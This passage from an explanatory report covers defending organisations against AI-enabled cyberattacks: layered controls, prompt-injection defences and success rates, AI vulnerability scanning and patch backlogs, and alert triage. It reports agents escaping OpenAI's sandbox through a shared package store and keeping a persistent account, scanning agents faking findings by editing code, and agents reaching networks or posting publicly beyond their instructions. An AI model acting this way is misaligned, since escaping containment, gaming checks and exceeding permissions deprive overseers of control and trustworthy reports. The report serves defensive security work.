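But the same result is a reason to keep some friction. Progress rose with the logarithm of computing, so if ten times the computing yields four more steps, the next four take ten times as much again. Obstacles therefore make an attack more expensive even when they don't stop it. According to Axios, the companies behind the August open letter wanted to make AI-enabled break-ins more expensive as well as more difficult. A low-skilled attacker may also give up on a well-defended target. The one AWS followed repeatedly failed against patched services and closed ports, and went looking for easier victims.

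The same measure can be friction or a barrier, depending on what it protects. Suppose a limit on login attempts holds an attacker to around 80,000 guesses. That may well be enough to find a password from a list of common ones. But eight random lower-case letters and digits allow about 2.8 trillion combinations, so the same guesses would have about one chance in 35 million.

### Controls that don't fail together

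Both Brockman and OpenAI's incident report recommend several barriers, because any single one can fail. Brockman describes systems in which a catastrophe requires multiple independent controls to fail at once. OpenAI recommends overlapping controls for prevention, detection and mitigation, because an attacker may find a previously unknown flaw in any one of them.

Independence matters more than the number of controls. Suppose three controls each let an intruder past one time in ten. If their failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in a thousand:

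1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

Now suppose all three controls rely on the same login service, and one time in twenty an attacker can take over that service and make all three fail. Each control might still fail only one time in ten overall, but all three now fail together at least one time in twenty, or at least 50 times as often as before. If every failure came through the login service, all three would fail together one time in ten, and the second and third controls would add no protection.

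The calculation also depends on what "one time in ten" means. For a control that only adds friction, it may be the chance of getting past on each attempt, and an agent can keep trying. With a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt, an agent has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand independent attempts. For a closed network path, the figure is better read as the share of organisations that have left the path open by mistake. If the path really is closed, retrying doesn't help. Stacking controls is therefore worth much more when at least some of them are hard barriers.

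OpenAI's own test environment had this weakness. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the package store, a shared service with its own connection that bypassed both controls between the agent and the internet. In late June, agents had also exploited a flaw in the store to give the sandboxes' shared credential administrator access.

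OpenAI says an attacker facing independent controls must defeat them all simultaneously. This seems too optimistic, because agents can defeat one control, keep what they gained and start on the next. After the June compromise, the agents created a permanent account on the package store and used their access for more than a week. Layers of prevention need detection between them, or an attacker can defeat them one at a time.

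Since the incident, OpenAI has removed the package store from that research environment. It now isolates high-risk workloads with two separate network layers, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster, and uses technical controls meant to stop those workloads from changing their own network boundaries. OpenAI also warns that several unrelated changes over a few days can open an unintended gap, so organisations have to keep testing whether the barriers are still in place.

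Security tools can also be a shared weakness. In eight of the ten runs on the company network in Balassone and colleagues' experiment, the attackers took over the defender's management tool. The tool could run commands on every machine it managed, so one default password was enough to get past the protections on all of them. Software with that much access should have a hardware-bound login and a place on the network that ordinary machines can't contact.

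### Protecting AI systems from planted instructions and files

A company that gives an agent access to its mail and records gives attackers another account to exploit. Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) traces nearly all attacks through an agent's tools to this problem, because the text a tool returns enters the agent's planning without being marked as untrusted. The survey also cites a large study of live systems that found such attacks to be common. A tool's description can also carry an attack by steering the agent towards the wrong function, even when the code has no flaw.

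One approach is to make the model better at refusing malicious instructions. When Anthropic tested its browser agent in August 2025, prompt injections succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new safeguards and 11.2% with them. The lower rate is still far too high for an agent that regularly reads messages from strangers.

Newer attacks succeeded more often against other defences. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) tested messages that combined false urgency, invented authority and faked consent to make agents reveal private data. The strongest attack had leakage rates of 54.7%, 69.7% and 75.6% against three versions of one defence. Another attack reached 89.9% where the only protection was a short instruction to respect privacy. Adding a second model to filter what the agent sent out did not stop the leaks either. An organisation should therefore expect its agent to be fooled sometimes.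 The figures don't show that agents became easier to fool between 2025 and 2026, because these tests used different agents and attacks from Anthropic's.

The more robust approach is to limit what an agent can do once it has been fooled. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* proposes information flow control, in which software tracks where data came from and controls where it can go, even if the model has been fooled. Some systems also feed instructions and outside data to the model through separate channels. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* reports that this separation substantially reduces successful injections in controlled tests.

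The survey treats least privilege as the basic rule, meaning that an agent should have only the permissions its current task requires and lose them when the task ends. An agent answering one customer's question, for example, should have access only to that customer's record. It then can't send out the whole database, even if it follows a hidden instruction to do so.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) estimates the benefit for a medical system. It uses the exploitability part of CVSS, a standard scoring system for flaws, which multiplies a constant by four factors. Three of them are whether an attacker can strike over a network, how complex the attack is and whether a user has to take part. The fourth is the level of privilege the attacker needs. Tighter permissions raise that level from low (0.62) to high (0.27) and leave the rest alone:

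- Before: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × **0.62** × 0.85 ≈ 2.84
- After: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × **0.27** × 0.85 ≈ 1.23

The score falls by more than half only because the formula assigns a fixed value to each level. The score is useful for comparing possible repairs, but it is little help in estimating how often a real attack would succeed.

Developers mostly agree on limiting agents. In its Secure AI Framework, which it extended to agents in October 2025, Google asks that every agent have a human controller, limited powers and actions that people can observe. Cisco recommends running the most capable models in tightly controlled sandboxes, because even a generally well-behaved model had rare but severe failures.

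Data pipelines, which process files automatically, need the same caution. Hugging Face's workers would be safer if they opened each file in a sandbox with no route to internal systems and no valuable credentials. Checking files for malicious content helps, but the file that started the July leak used a documented feature of its format, so a scanner looking for known malware might well have missed it.

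### Equipment that nobody can patch in a day

Hospitals and industrial plants can object that much of this advice assumes an office full of laptops. A restart in the middle of treatment can harm a patient, and a failed update can stop a production line. Some equipment cannot be changed without its manufacturer's approval, and some manufacturers no longer issue fixes. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* acknowledges that many such organisations have small staffs and budgets and defend "complex and aging systems".

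The objection is right about the equipment, but Anthropic applies the 24-hour rule only to internet-facing applications, and recommends automatic updates only where an outage would be acceptable. An infusion pump should not be internet-facing. A hospital that can't patch the pump can still remove every network route to it except the few necessary ones, and make staff log in through a gateway that checks both the person and their device. The gateway is ordinary software that the hospital can update within a day.

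Where attackers can still reach a flaw, Cisco suggests shields that organisations can update separately from the equipment. For example, a filter in front of a machine might block the kind of request that triggers a known flaw, without any change to the machine. This gives the organisation more time to deal with the flaw, but an attacker can still use it by finding another way to trigger it or a route round the filter. In the long term, Cisco advises removing anything that nobody can patch or support. This is sound advice, although a hospital may have to choose between replacing a scanner and hiring nurses.

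The segmented network in Balassone and colleagues' experiment modelled a healthcare provider, so the results are encouraging for hospitals that can build a similar one. But hurried changes can be dangerous. In one run on the company network, the defending agent caused five incidents by hardening too aggressively. On a hospital ward, such mistakes could do as much harm as an intruder, so staff should test new firewall rules before an emergency.

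Specialisation no longer reliably protects industrial equipment from AI attacks. In May 2026, AISI reported that a version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", its simulated attack on an industrial control system. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts. AISI's simulations have no active defenders or defensive tools, and the agent is not penalised for setting off alerts, so a well-run plant should be harder to attack. A small water company with nobody watching its alerts at night may be closer to the simulation.

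Anthropic advises organisations without a security team to turn on automatic updates, use passkeys and rent services such as email and databases from a provider that patches them. Renting is probably safer for a clinic than running its own old mail server, but thousands of clinics may then depend on the same provider and share its weaknesses. Each clinic still needs a backup that the provider's administrators can't alter, and a way to treat patients while the service is down.

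## Using AI agents to find and fix weaknesses first

Patching protects an organisation only from flaws that somebody has already reported. Its own software will contain unreported flaws, and so will software it buys, like the package store through which OpenAI's agents escaped. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore advise defenders to use AI agents to search their own code and systems for flaws before attackers do.

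OpenAI says defenders have two advantages over attackers. They can give an agent their source code, and they can use the newest models while attackers rely on open-weight models that are some months behind. Both advantages are limited, because anyone can read open-source code and some attackers also use commercial models.

### Four measures for OpenAI and ten steps for everyone else

Brockman describes four ways OpenAI protects itself. Its models check code changes and help developers fix flaws before release. They sort almost all security alerts before a person sees them. They search continuously for routes an attacker could take, such as accounts with too many permissions, and test whether OpenAI's systems are as secure as its staff believe. The fourth is ordinary security: network isolation, monitoring, limited permissions and safe patching.

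His ten steps for other organisations fall to different people.

| Who | Step | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 1 | Give security and engineering teams support and resources, and rehearse an attack |
| Managers | 10 | Run experiments and hack weeks, and build on what works |
| Security team | 2 | Get a capable coding agent and approve its access to the most important systems |
| Security team | 3 | Add security "skills", which are reusable instructions, first other people's and then the team's own |
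| Security team | 4 | Assess the organisation's systems at once, starting with internet-facing services, logins and deployment pipelines |
| Security team | 5 | Have the agent sort the existing backlog of reported flaws |
| Security team | 8 | Automate the sorting of alerts gradually |
| Security team | 9 | Apply for a restricted cyber model and practise investigating with it |
| Software teams | 6 | Have agents review code changes before merging them |
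| Software teams | 7 | Have the agent write and test fixes, with a person reviewing the consequential ones |

The steps for managers are the vaguest. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* more specifically recommends that leaders pause lower-priority projects, pay for dedicated staff, and name both an executive sponsor and someone in charge of delivery. In its six-week schedule, engineers start fixing urgent problems in the first week, while others are still listing the company's systems.

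Many teams should probably swap steps 4 and 5. A team with hundreds of unsorted reports doesn't need more yet, and sorting the old ones is an easy way to learn how far to trust the agent. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) reports that some teams cleared hundreds of stale items in days by giving a model their backlog.

### Brockman's test on his own website

Brockman tried the approach on his personal website, a simple static site, using a publicly available model. In about 15 minutes, the agent listed 13 issues. For example, other people could forge email from his domain, and the site used an insecure version of a common code library. He then told the agent to fix the issues, which took about an hour. It changed settings through a control panel in his browser, removed the library and moved the site to another host.

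The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* calls this demonstration the most persuasive part of Brockman's post. The demonstration does show that an agent can work through a long list of small jobs the owner would never have got round to. Brockman was only vaguely familiar with many of the settings.

It is much weaker evidence about a company's systems. Brockman thinks many of the 13 issues could not be exploited on their own. He reports no independent check of the findings or the repairs, and no comparison with the free scanners that look for the same missing settings. His site also has one owner, who could approve a move to a new host immediately, whereas in a company such a move might break something another team relies on. He also let the agent change live settings, but he recommends read-only access for a company's first attempts at sorting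 alerts.

### The Defense Factory, stage by stage

The Defense Factory grew out of an internal "code red" at OpenAI, in which more than 250 people looked for flaws across over 100 service areas. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. OpenAI then made this a continuous process in which agents do most of the routine work and people review consequential changes.

Before the first stage, agents build an inventory that links each exposed address to the code behind it and the team that owns it. The table combines the playbook with OpenAI's longer description of the stages.

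| Stage | Input | Output | Common failure | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Inventory, source code, security policy, list of likely threats | Possible flaws, added to those already reported | Findings wait for someone to investigate | How much of the system agents can test |
| Validate | Possible flaws and a copy of the application that runs | Flaws that an agent has reproduced, with evidence | Duplicates hide the priorities | Whether engineers can trust the findings |
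| Assign | Validated flaws, ownership records | An issue with a named owner | Findings wait for an owner | Where findings stall |
| Fix | The issue, the evidence and the code's own instructions | A tested patch for a person to review | Engineers repeat the investigation | Staff time and cost, which the playbook tracks for the whole process |
| Verify | The fix as deployed | Evidence that the flaw has gone | The team treats a merged patch as finished | Whether fixes close exposures faster without breaking services |

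Suppose an agent reads the code of a billing site and suspects that customers can see one another's invoices by changing a number in the web address. To confirm this, it starts a private copy of the site with two invented customers, logs in as one and requests the other's invoice. If the invoice appears, the flaw is real. A second report, about the download button, has the same cause, so the agent merges the two. The inventory shows that the billing team owns the page. The agent writes the missing access check and a test, and a billing engineer approves them. After the fix is released, another agent repeats the request on the live site.

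OpenAI learned from its own sprint why the last step matters. In follow-up checks, it found that some patches its engineers had merged were not running on all of its machines. An attacker can still use a flaw that a company has fixed only in its code repository.

OpenAI also reported that agents identified 37% of the sprint's findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% in a running system. After that check, the false-positive rate was 0.81%. Teams accepted 90.6% of the findings routed to them, and OpenAI rolled back 0.53% of the fixes. The 80% that agents did not reproduce were not all false alarms, because some tests failed only because they lacked a dependency or the right configuration. The check that keeps false positives low may therefore delay fixes for real flaws that can't be reproduced in the test copy. OpenAI gave no totals, so readers can't tell how many flaws it fixed or how many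 are left.

### What other companies found

The playbook gives three examples. OpenAI uses models to continuously test its own network isolation. At Ramp, a financial software company, agents found and patched about 100 issues in six days, and people reviewed the changes. Cloudflare, which runs a large network that protects websites, scanned 128 code repositories.

Cloudflare's example is the most useful because the company also published what happened to the findings. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) gives these totals:

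| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws from the discovery agents | 20,799 |
| Survived validation | 12,057 |
| Total after adding another system's findings | 13,841 |
| Duplicates | 5,442 |
| Wrong repository or low risk | 1,154 |
| Left for engineers | 7,245 |

Duplicates made up 39% of the combined total, close to OpenAI's 37%. Without validation and merging, engineers would have had to read roughly three times as many reports.

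Unlike scanners, some agents produced false findings by editing the source code so that their exploit would work, then reporting the flaw they had created. Others wrote tests that proved something trivial, such as that a command for running programs runs programs. Cloudflare now requires each agent to state who the attacker is and which boundary they cross. The exploit has to work on the untouched code, and a different AI model tries to disprove the finding. A single scan still found only about half of what repeated scans did, so a clean result is weak evidence that the code is safe.

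*Building an agentic harness that outlasts the model*, from the online shopping company Shopify, describes an audit in which a model reported more than 30 possible vulnerabilities. After checking, none was rated above medium severity, and some were false. Shopify kept the system because its scans have found real flaws elsewhere.

### Deciding what counts as a flaw

Anthropic advised organisations in April to scan their own code with the kind of model an attacker would use. It suggested starting with one internet-facing service, especially the code that handles logins and input from strangers, and setting aside engineers' time for repairs. Organisations can then use the cost of doing that service properly to estimate the cost of the rest.

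Its May guide, *Using LLMs to secure source code*, covers much the same loop as the Defense Factory but puts more emphasis on preparing for the scan. The team first writes a threat model, a document listing the users and inputs it trusts and the attacks it cares about. Without one, an agent may report that an administrator can change the site's settings, which administrators are supposed to be able to do. A security chief said the AI model had "good context of the code, but not good context of us". For one team, 40% of findings were false positives even though the exploits worked, because the developers had never meant to protect against those attacks.

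Anthropic also advises using separate agents to search for flaws and to check the findings. Agents asked to do both left out real flaws that a separate checker would have confirmed. An independent checker roughly halved the number of findings that nobody could exploit, and requiring the checker to build a working exploit brought false positives close to zero. These figures come from teams that Anthropic worked with, so other organisations may get worse results.

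Agents that search for weaknesses need their own sandbox. One team told its agent that it had no network access, but the agent found that it could download files from the code-hosting site GitHub. Another team's agent replied to a public GitHub discussion during a scan. Neither agent did any harm, but both had hacking skills, and their teams had relied on instructions where they needed a technical barrier.

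### Reports that a person has checked

Companies that scan open-source software also have to report the flaws they find to its maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. In its April guidance, Anthropic says nobody should send a report until a person has verified the flaw and is willing to sign their name to the report. The report should explain the flaw in plain language, trace it through the code and include a way to reproduce it, a proposed fix and a statement that AI was involved. As a test, the sender should close the editor and explain the flaw from memory.

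The experience of curl, a free data-transfer tool with an estimated 30 billion installations, suggests that verification solves only part of the problem. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, says invented flaws have practically disappeared from AI-written reports since spring 2026, but he now receives too many accurate reports. They run to hundreds of lines, and many describe combinations of options that no real user would choose.

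In November, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had signed up for sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs with no security risk, and three were not bugs. The last was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. So 91% of the reports identified something worth fixing, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Some of the difference is because curl had recently adopted a stricter definition of a vulnerability.

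Because of the volume, curl has asked people since 26 October to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that more volunteers can help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws.

### How many of Project Glasswing's flaws were real, and how many got fixed

Anthropic gave about 50 partners its Mythos Preview model to secure important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks found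 75 bugs using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with its usual five to ten a month.

Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes running totals on its disclosure dashboard. By 2 November, its models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009, or 94.2%, to be real.

That 94.2% is generous because it includes flaws that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because they lie outside what the project tries to protect. The curl results suggest how a security firm and a maintainer could reach 94% and 11% from the same reports. Claude and the maintainers also disagreed about severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of the findings they had both scored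 as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

Garrity also found that Anthropic's public ledger listed 245 withdrawn findings and 202 fixed ones in September, while the dashboard showed 421 fixes. Some withdrawals may have innocent causes, such as duplicate reports, but the mismatch between the two counts of fixes is harder to explain. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone can check the comparison against the ledger.

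Most of the reported flaws remain open.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled, but the number without a known patch tripled. Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23 a week. The real gap is probably smaller, because some projects fix flaws without announcing it and some reports will never need a fix, but neither seems likely to close it.

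Despite Anthropic's own rule about checking, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without the outside firms' review. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, but others have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need time to write patches.

Companies repair their own code much faster than volunteer maintainers do, because they can order engineers to make a fix, while volunteers have to find the time. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning product for businesses, its users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

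### Why repair falls behind

Agents can search many programs at once, but someone who understands the program has to check each fix. In Cloudflare's example of a typical repository, agents scan the code and draft 80 fixes in about 14 hours. Getting the ten most serious fixes into live systems takes five days, and the rest take 15 to 20 days, because releasing all 80 at once would risk breaking things.

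Suppose agents find 40 real flaws a week at a company whose engineers have 125 hours a week for security repairs. Each repair takes five hours, two to write and three to review and test, so the engineers fix 25 flaws a week and the backlog of unfixed flaws grows by 15. After 26 weeks the backlog is 390, and a flaw that joins the end of the queue waits almost 16 weeks. If the company doubles its scanning and finds 80 flaws a week, the backlog grows by 55 a week instead.

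Having agents write the patches saves the two hours of writing, but engineers must also review the drafts they reject. If each draft takes three hours of engineers' time and a share *p* of the drafts is good enough, engineers spend an average of 3 ÷ *p* hours per accepted fix.

| Who writes the patch | Drafts good enough | Staff hours per fix | Fixes a week | Weekly change in backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
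| Engineers | – | 5 | 25 | +15 |
| Agents | 100% | 3 | 42 | −2 |
| Agents | 75% | 4 | 31 | +9 |
| Agents | 60% | 5 | 25 | +15 |
| Agents | 26% | 11.5 | 11 | +29 |

With these numbers, agents save time only if more than 60% of their drafts are good enough. The calculation assumes that a bad draft takes as long to review as a good one and that engineers keep asking for new drafts. In practice they would often correct a draft or write the patch themselves.

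The 26% in the last row comes from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), which analysed 6,080 patches that two models wrote for six recently disclosed flaws. Only 26% of the patches fixed the flaw cleanly. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed how the program behaved, and 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one or both. Correct guidance raised the share of clean fixes to 31%, and wrong guidance lowered it to 15%.

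1Password chose flaws that needed changes in several places, so the models should do better at fixing simple bugs. It also ran the models with default settings and cost limits, which reviewers later told the company may have worsened the results. Anthropic responded that people should judge patches by running them instead of reading them, and that experts should still make the final decision.

OpenAI's rollback rate of 0.53% measures something different, although it looks far better. It covers fixes that had already passed tests and review. Engineers usually roll back a change because it broke something, so they have no reason to roll back a patch that breaks nothing but only partly fixes the flaw. More than a third of the successful patches in 1Password's test blocked the known route to the flaw without removing the flaw itself. This is a good reason to have a separate agent attack the deployed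 fix by other routes as well as repeat the original exploit.

A growing backlog is tolerable if the team fixes the dangerous flaws first. The company in the example could fix each week's five worst flaws within days, even while the total climbed. But the rankings are unreliable. The maintainers' scores suggest that models overrate many flaws, and Palo Alto Networks' researchers found that models were also getting better at linking several minor flaws into one serious attack. A low-ranked flaw may matter because of another that an agent finds next month, so the team has to rank the list again after each scan.

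### Advice from companies that sell the tools

The developers' commercial interest in this advice is clearest in OpenAI's playbook, which builds its stages around the company's own coding agent. Cloudflare, one of the playbook's examples, now offers customers a service that uses similar methods to find vulnerabilities and propose fixes. *The Next Web* credits Brockman with sharing useful advice for free, but notes that OpenAI had filed privately for a stock market listing.

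When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complained in the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* that the company had given no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing security tools. She also argued that Anthropic had prevented experts from checking its claims by withholding the model. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move", objected that almost nothing had been patched, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

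Anthropic has since addressed part of the complaint. It publishes the share of reviewed findings that were valid, along with a digital fingerprint of each finding in its ledger, so outsiders can later check that it has not altered the details. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* describes AI companies' reports on attackers who misuse their models as marketing, but gives the companies some credit for openness. That judgment seems fair for Anthropic's published findings too. The comparison with existing tools is still the weakest point.

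Groups that don't sell these tools have found strong evidence that they work, but less evidence that any particular model is needed. In controlled tests, AISI saw Mythos Preview discover and exploit vulnerabilities by itself. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of the ability to exploit flaws, and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear whether the model was also much better at finding flaws. The number of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million in credits for the project, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

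curl offers the hardest test, because its maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability there, as Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, announced in May. He saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. A community effort then turned up 18 more, all of low or medium severity, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. One of them had been in the code for 25 years. Mythos Preview had missed them or not reported them, which counts against relying on any one scan, however good the model.

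An organisation can test some of this itself by restoring, in a sandbox, old versions of its private code that contain flaws it has since fixed. It can then see which tools find the flaws and whether their patches match its engineers' fixes. Cloudflare found that different models caught different bugs in the same code, and it built its system so that it could swap models.

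## Detecting and investigating an attack that moves at machine speed

Even a company that scans and patches well will leave some flaws open, so it also has to detect intruders who exploit them. Large organisations usually record more warning signs than they can read. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cite a study in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67% of them unreviewed. In some organisations, as many as 99% of alerts are false alarms.

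Anthropic recommends having an AI model investigate every alert before a person sees it, so that people can concentrate on the ones that need judgement.

### How a triage agent handles an alert

Alerts usually come from fixed rules, such as one that fires whenever a program's account logs in from a new machine. The triage agent starts from the alert and looks for context, mostly in the organisation's SIEM, which collects logs from its computers, networks and login services. Anthropic suggests giving the agent only the few tools it needs to query the data, reason about it and report, and letting it choose how to investigate.

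Suppose the account that runs a company's nightly backup logs in at 03:12 from a web server. The agent looks up the account's logins for the past month and finds that they all came from the backup server. It also finds that the web server read a folder of credentials in the previous hour, and it finds no record of planned maintenance. It then reports in a fixed format that the login is probably malicious and urgent, links to the three supporting log entries, and notes anything it could not check. An analyst accepts the verdict, rejects it or escalates the case. Because the format is fixed, the team can count how often analysts overrule the agent and on which kinds of alert.

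The agent gets read-only access because it will sometimes be wrong, and because attackers write some of what it reads, such as file names and web requests. With read-only access, a mistaken agent can give a wrong verdict, but it can't delete a log or lock the finance department out of its accounts. Logs often contain credentials, so the agent should also be unable to send data outside the organisation.

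The evidence that AI helps defenders respond faster is encouraging, but it comes mostly from tests, with few independent evaluations on live networks. In one controlled test that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, analysts with AI help finished investigations 45% to 61% faster, and more accurately. In a simulated exercise, a partly autonomous agent called CyberAlly cut the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes and halved the number of alerts that people had to review. An improvement of that size would matter against attackers who need less than three hours.

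Attacks are harder to identify in industrial plants, where an alarm may indicate an attack, a failing pump or normal variation, and few plants have staff who understand both the computers and the machinery. An AI agent could help operators interpret the alarm without being given any control of the equipment, but only 10% of industrial control systems use any AI on their process data.

### Anthropic's two-week trial

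Anthropic advises teams to start with a single rule:

1. Choose one noisy rule with a known high rate of false alarms.
2. Connect a model to that rule's alerts, with read-only access to the underlying data.
3. Have the model return a structured verdict every time the rule fires.
4. Compare its verdicts with a human reviewer's for two weeks.
5. If they agree often enough, go on to the next rule.

The analysts in the CyberAlly exercise were similarly cautious. They reviewed every output at first and let the agent handle routine decisions only after it had proved reliable.

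The trial is a good way to begin, but agreement is a weak measure when most of a rule's alerts are false. Suppose the rule fires 50 times a day and 99% of its alerts are false. Over two weeks it produces 700 alerts, seven of them real. A model that dismissed every alert would agree with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time. Even a model that caught all seven might miss up to a third of real attacks in the long run, because seven cases are too few to measure its miss rate reliably.

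The team should therefore count missed attacks separately and add some attacks of its own. Anthropic recommends Atomic Red Team, an open-source library of small, safe tests that imitate attackers' techniques, for checking what an organisation's logs record. The same tests could supply the attack cases the trial lacks. To be fairly sure the model misses fewer than one attack in 100, the team would need about 300 varied cases without a miss.

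Anthropic prioritizes dwell time and coverage over all other metrics because it thinks automation can improve them most. A team can calculate dwell time only after working out when the intruder got in, so if investigators miss the first foothold, the figure will be too low.

Coverage can mean the share of alerts that are investigated, which a triage agent could raise to 100%. It can also mean the share of attack techniques that would set off an alert, and a triage agent doesn't help with techniques that never do. For this second kind of coverage, Anthropic suggests comparing the organisation's detection rules with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, starting with lateral movement and credential theft.

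### Five real alerts among 10,000

Even a very accurate triage agent will mostly escalate false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose an organisation gets 10,000 alerts a day and five of them are real. The agent escalates 99% of the real ones and wrongly escalates 2% of the false ones:

- Real alerts escalated: 5 × 0.99 ≈ 5
- False alerts escalated: 9,995 × 0.02 ≈ 200
- Total: about 205, of which about 5 are real

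Only one in 41 escalations (2.4%) is real. The agent has cut the number of alerts to review by 98%, but someone still has to read the remaining 205 carefully while expecting nearly all of them to be false alarms. If each takes 15 minutes, that is 51 hours of work a day, enough to occupy about nine analysts for six hours each.

The team can change the threshold at which the agent escalates. The table compares the original setting with two invented alternatives.

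| Setting | Real alerts caught | False alerts passed | Escalations a day | Share that are real | Analysts needed | Real alerts missed in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 0.2% | 24 | 18% | 1 | 50 |
| Original | 99% | 2% | 205 | 2.4% | 9 | 5 |
| Loose | 99.8% | 10% | 1,004 | 0.5% | 42 | 1 |

With the original setting, a company with three analysts would fall behind by more than 100 alerts a day, and a real alert in that backlog is effectively missed. The strict setting is probably safer for such a company, although its figures look worse. This calculation assumes an ordinary day. Anthropic advises teams to rehearse five incidents in the same week, because the usual exercise, with a single serious flaw, no longer tests them hard enough.

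Grouping related alerts helps more than moving the threshold. Suppose the 10,000 alerts come from 1,000 machines, ten from each, and all five real ones come from one compromised machine. The team now escalates a machine only when at least three of its alerts have passed triage at the original setting. An uncompromised machine has about a 0.09% chance of reaching three, so roughly one a day is escalated by accident, while the compromised machine almost certainly is escalated too. The analysts therefore get about two cases a day, one of which is real.

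In real networks, however, false alarms tend to bunch together, because one faulty backup job can trip the same rule all night. Attackers also spread out, as the agents did over 41 of Hugging Face's workers, so the team should group alerts by credential as well as by machine. Still, the example supports the advice of the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, to correlate activity across agents, identities and systems instead of triaging alerts one at a time.

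Evron's *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team* reports that security chiefs at a briefing on the July intrusion worried that large models respond too slowly to triage everything. They suggested using classifiers, which are smaller models that only sort inputs into categories.

### Signs that the attacker is an AI agent

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists four signs of an AI attacker: actions running in parallel, invented material in the logs, repeated actions, and routes that no person would take. Evron, who led the work on that report and runs an AI security company, adds that the agents followed brilliant attacks with very basic ones. The table pairs such signs with other possible explanations. Its last column is a judgement, because most methods of telling agents from people have had little testing against agents that try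 to hide.

| Sign | What else could explain it | How much it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast actions | An ordinary script | Little |
| Many different techniques at once | A large team, or several attackers | Something, especially with speed |
| Many short-lived machines | Normal cloud software | Little |
| Brilliant steps mixed with basic ones | A novice with good tools | Little |
| Log comments that read like an agent's reasoning | A person running AI-written scripts, or planting the text | Probable use of AI, but not autonomy |
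| Obeying planted text that only a language model would act on | Very little | A lot |

Matching files against known malware helps less than it used to. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe PROMPTFLUX, a malicious program Google found in 2025 that was designed to have a language model rewrite its entire code every hour. They expect agents' behaviour to be hard to profile as well, because an agent can vary its methods between attempts.

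Agents can also hide their pace by waiting between actions. In a study that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, six of 30 web-using agents tried to pass off their traffic as a person's, and all six were legitimate products. A company with many agents of its own is just as likely to mistake their activity for an attack, because normal use of AI agents on a platform looks much like one, as Evron notes. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends watching for machine accounts that behave like "a very fast, very tireless human". A company's own coding agent might fit that description, so the rule only works if the company knows which accounts its agents use and what they normally do.

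Evidence that an attacker used AI doesn't show whether a person was in charge. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, investigated a ten-hour breach in which an attacker left the tactical work to AI agents and had them write an 80-page audit of the victim's security. The investigators found parallel calls to several AI models, structured text files used to pass information between agents, and scripts that they judged to be AI-generated, yet a person was directing the operation. Pauses may be more informative, because if activity stops at each major decision and then resumes, someone may be reading the results and choosing what to do next.

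### Decoys and tripwires

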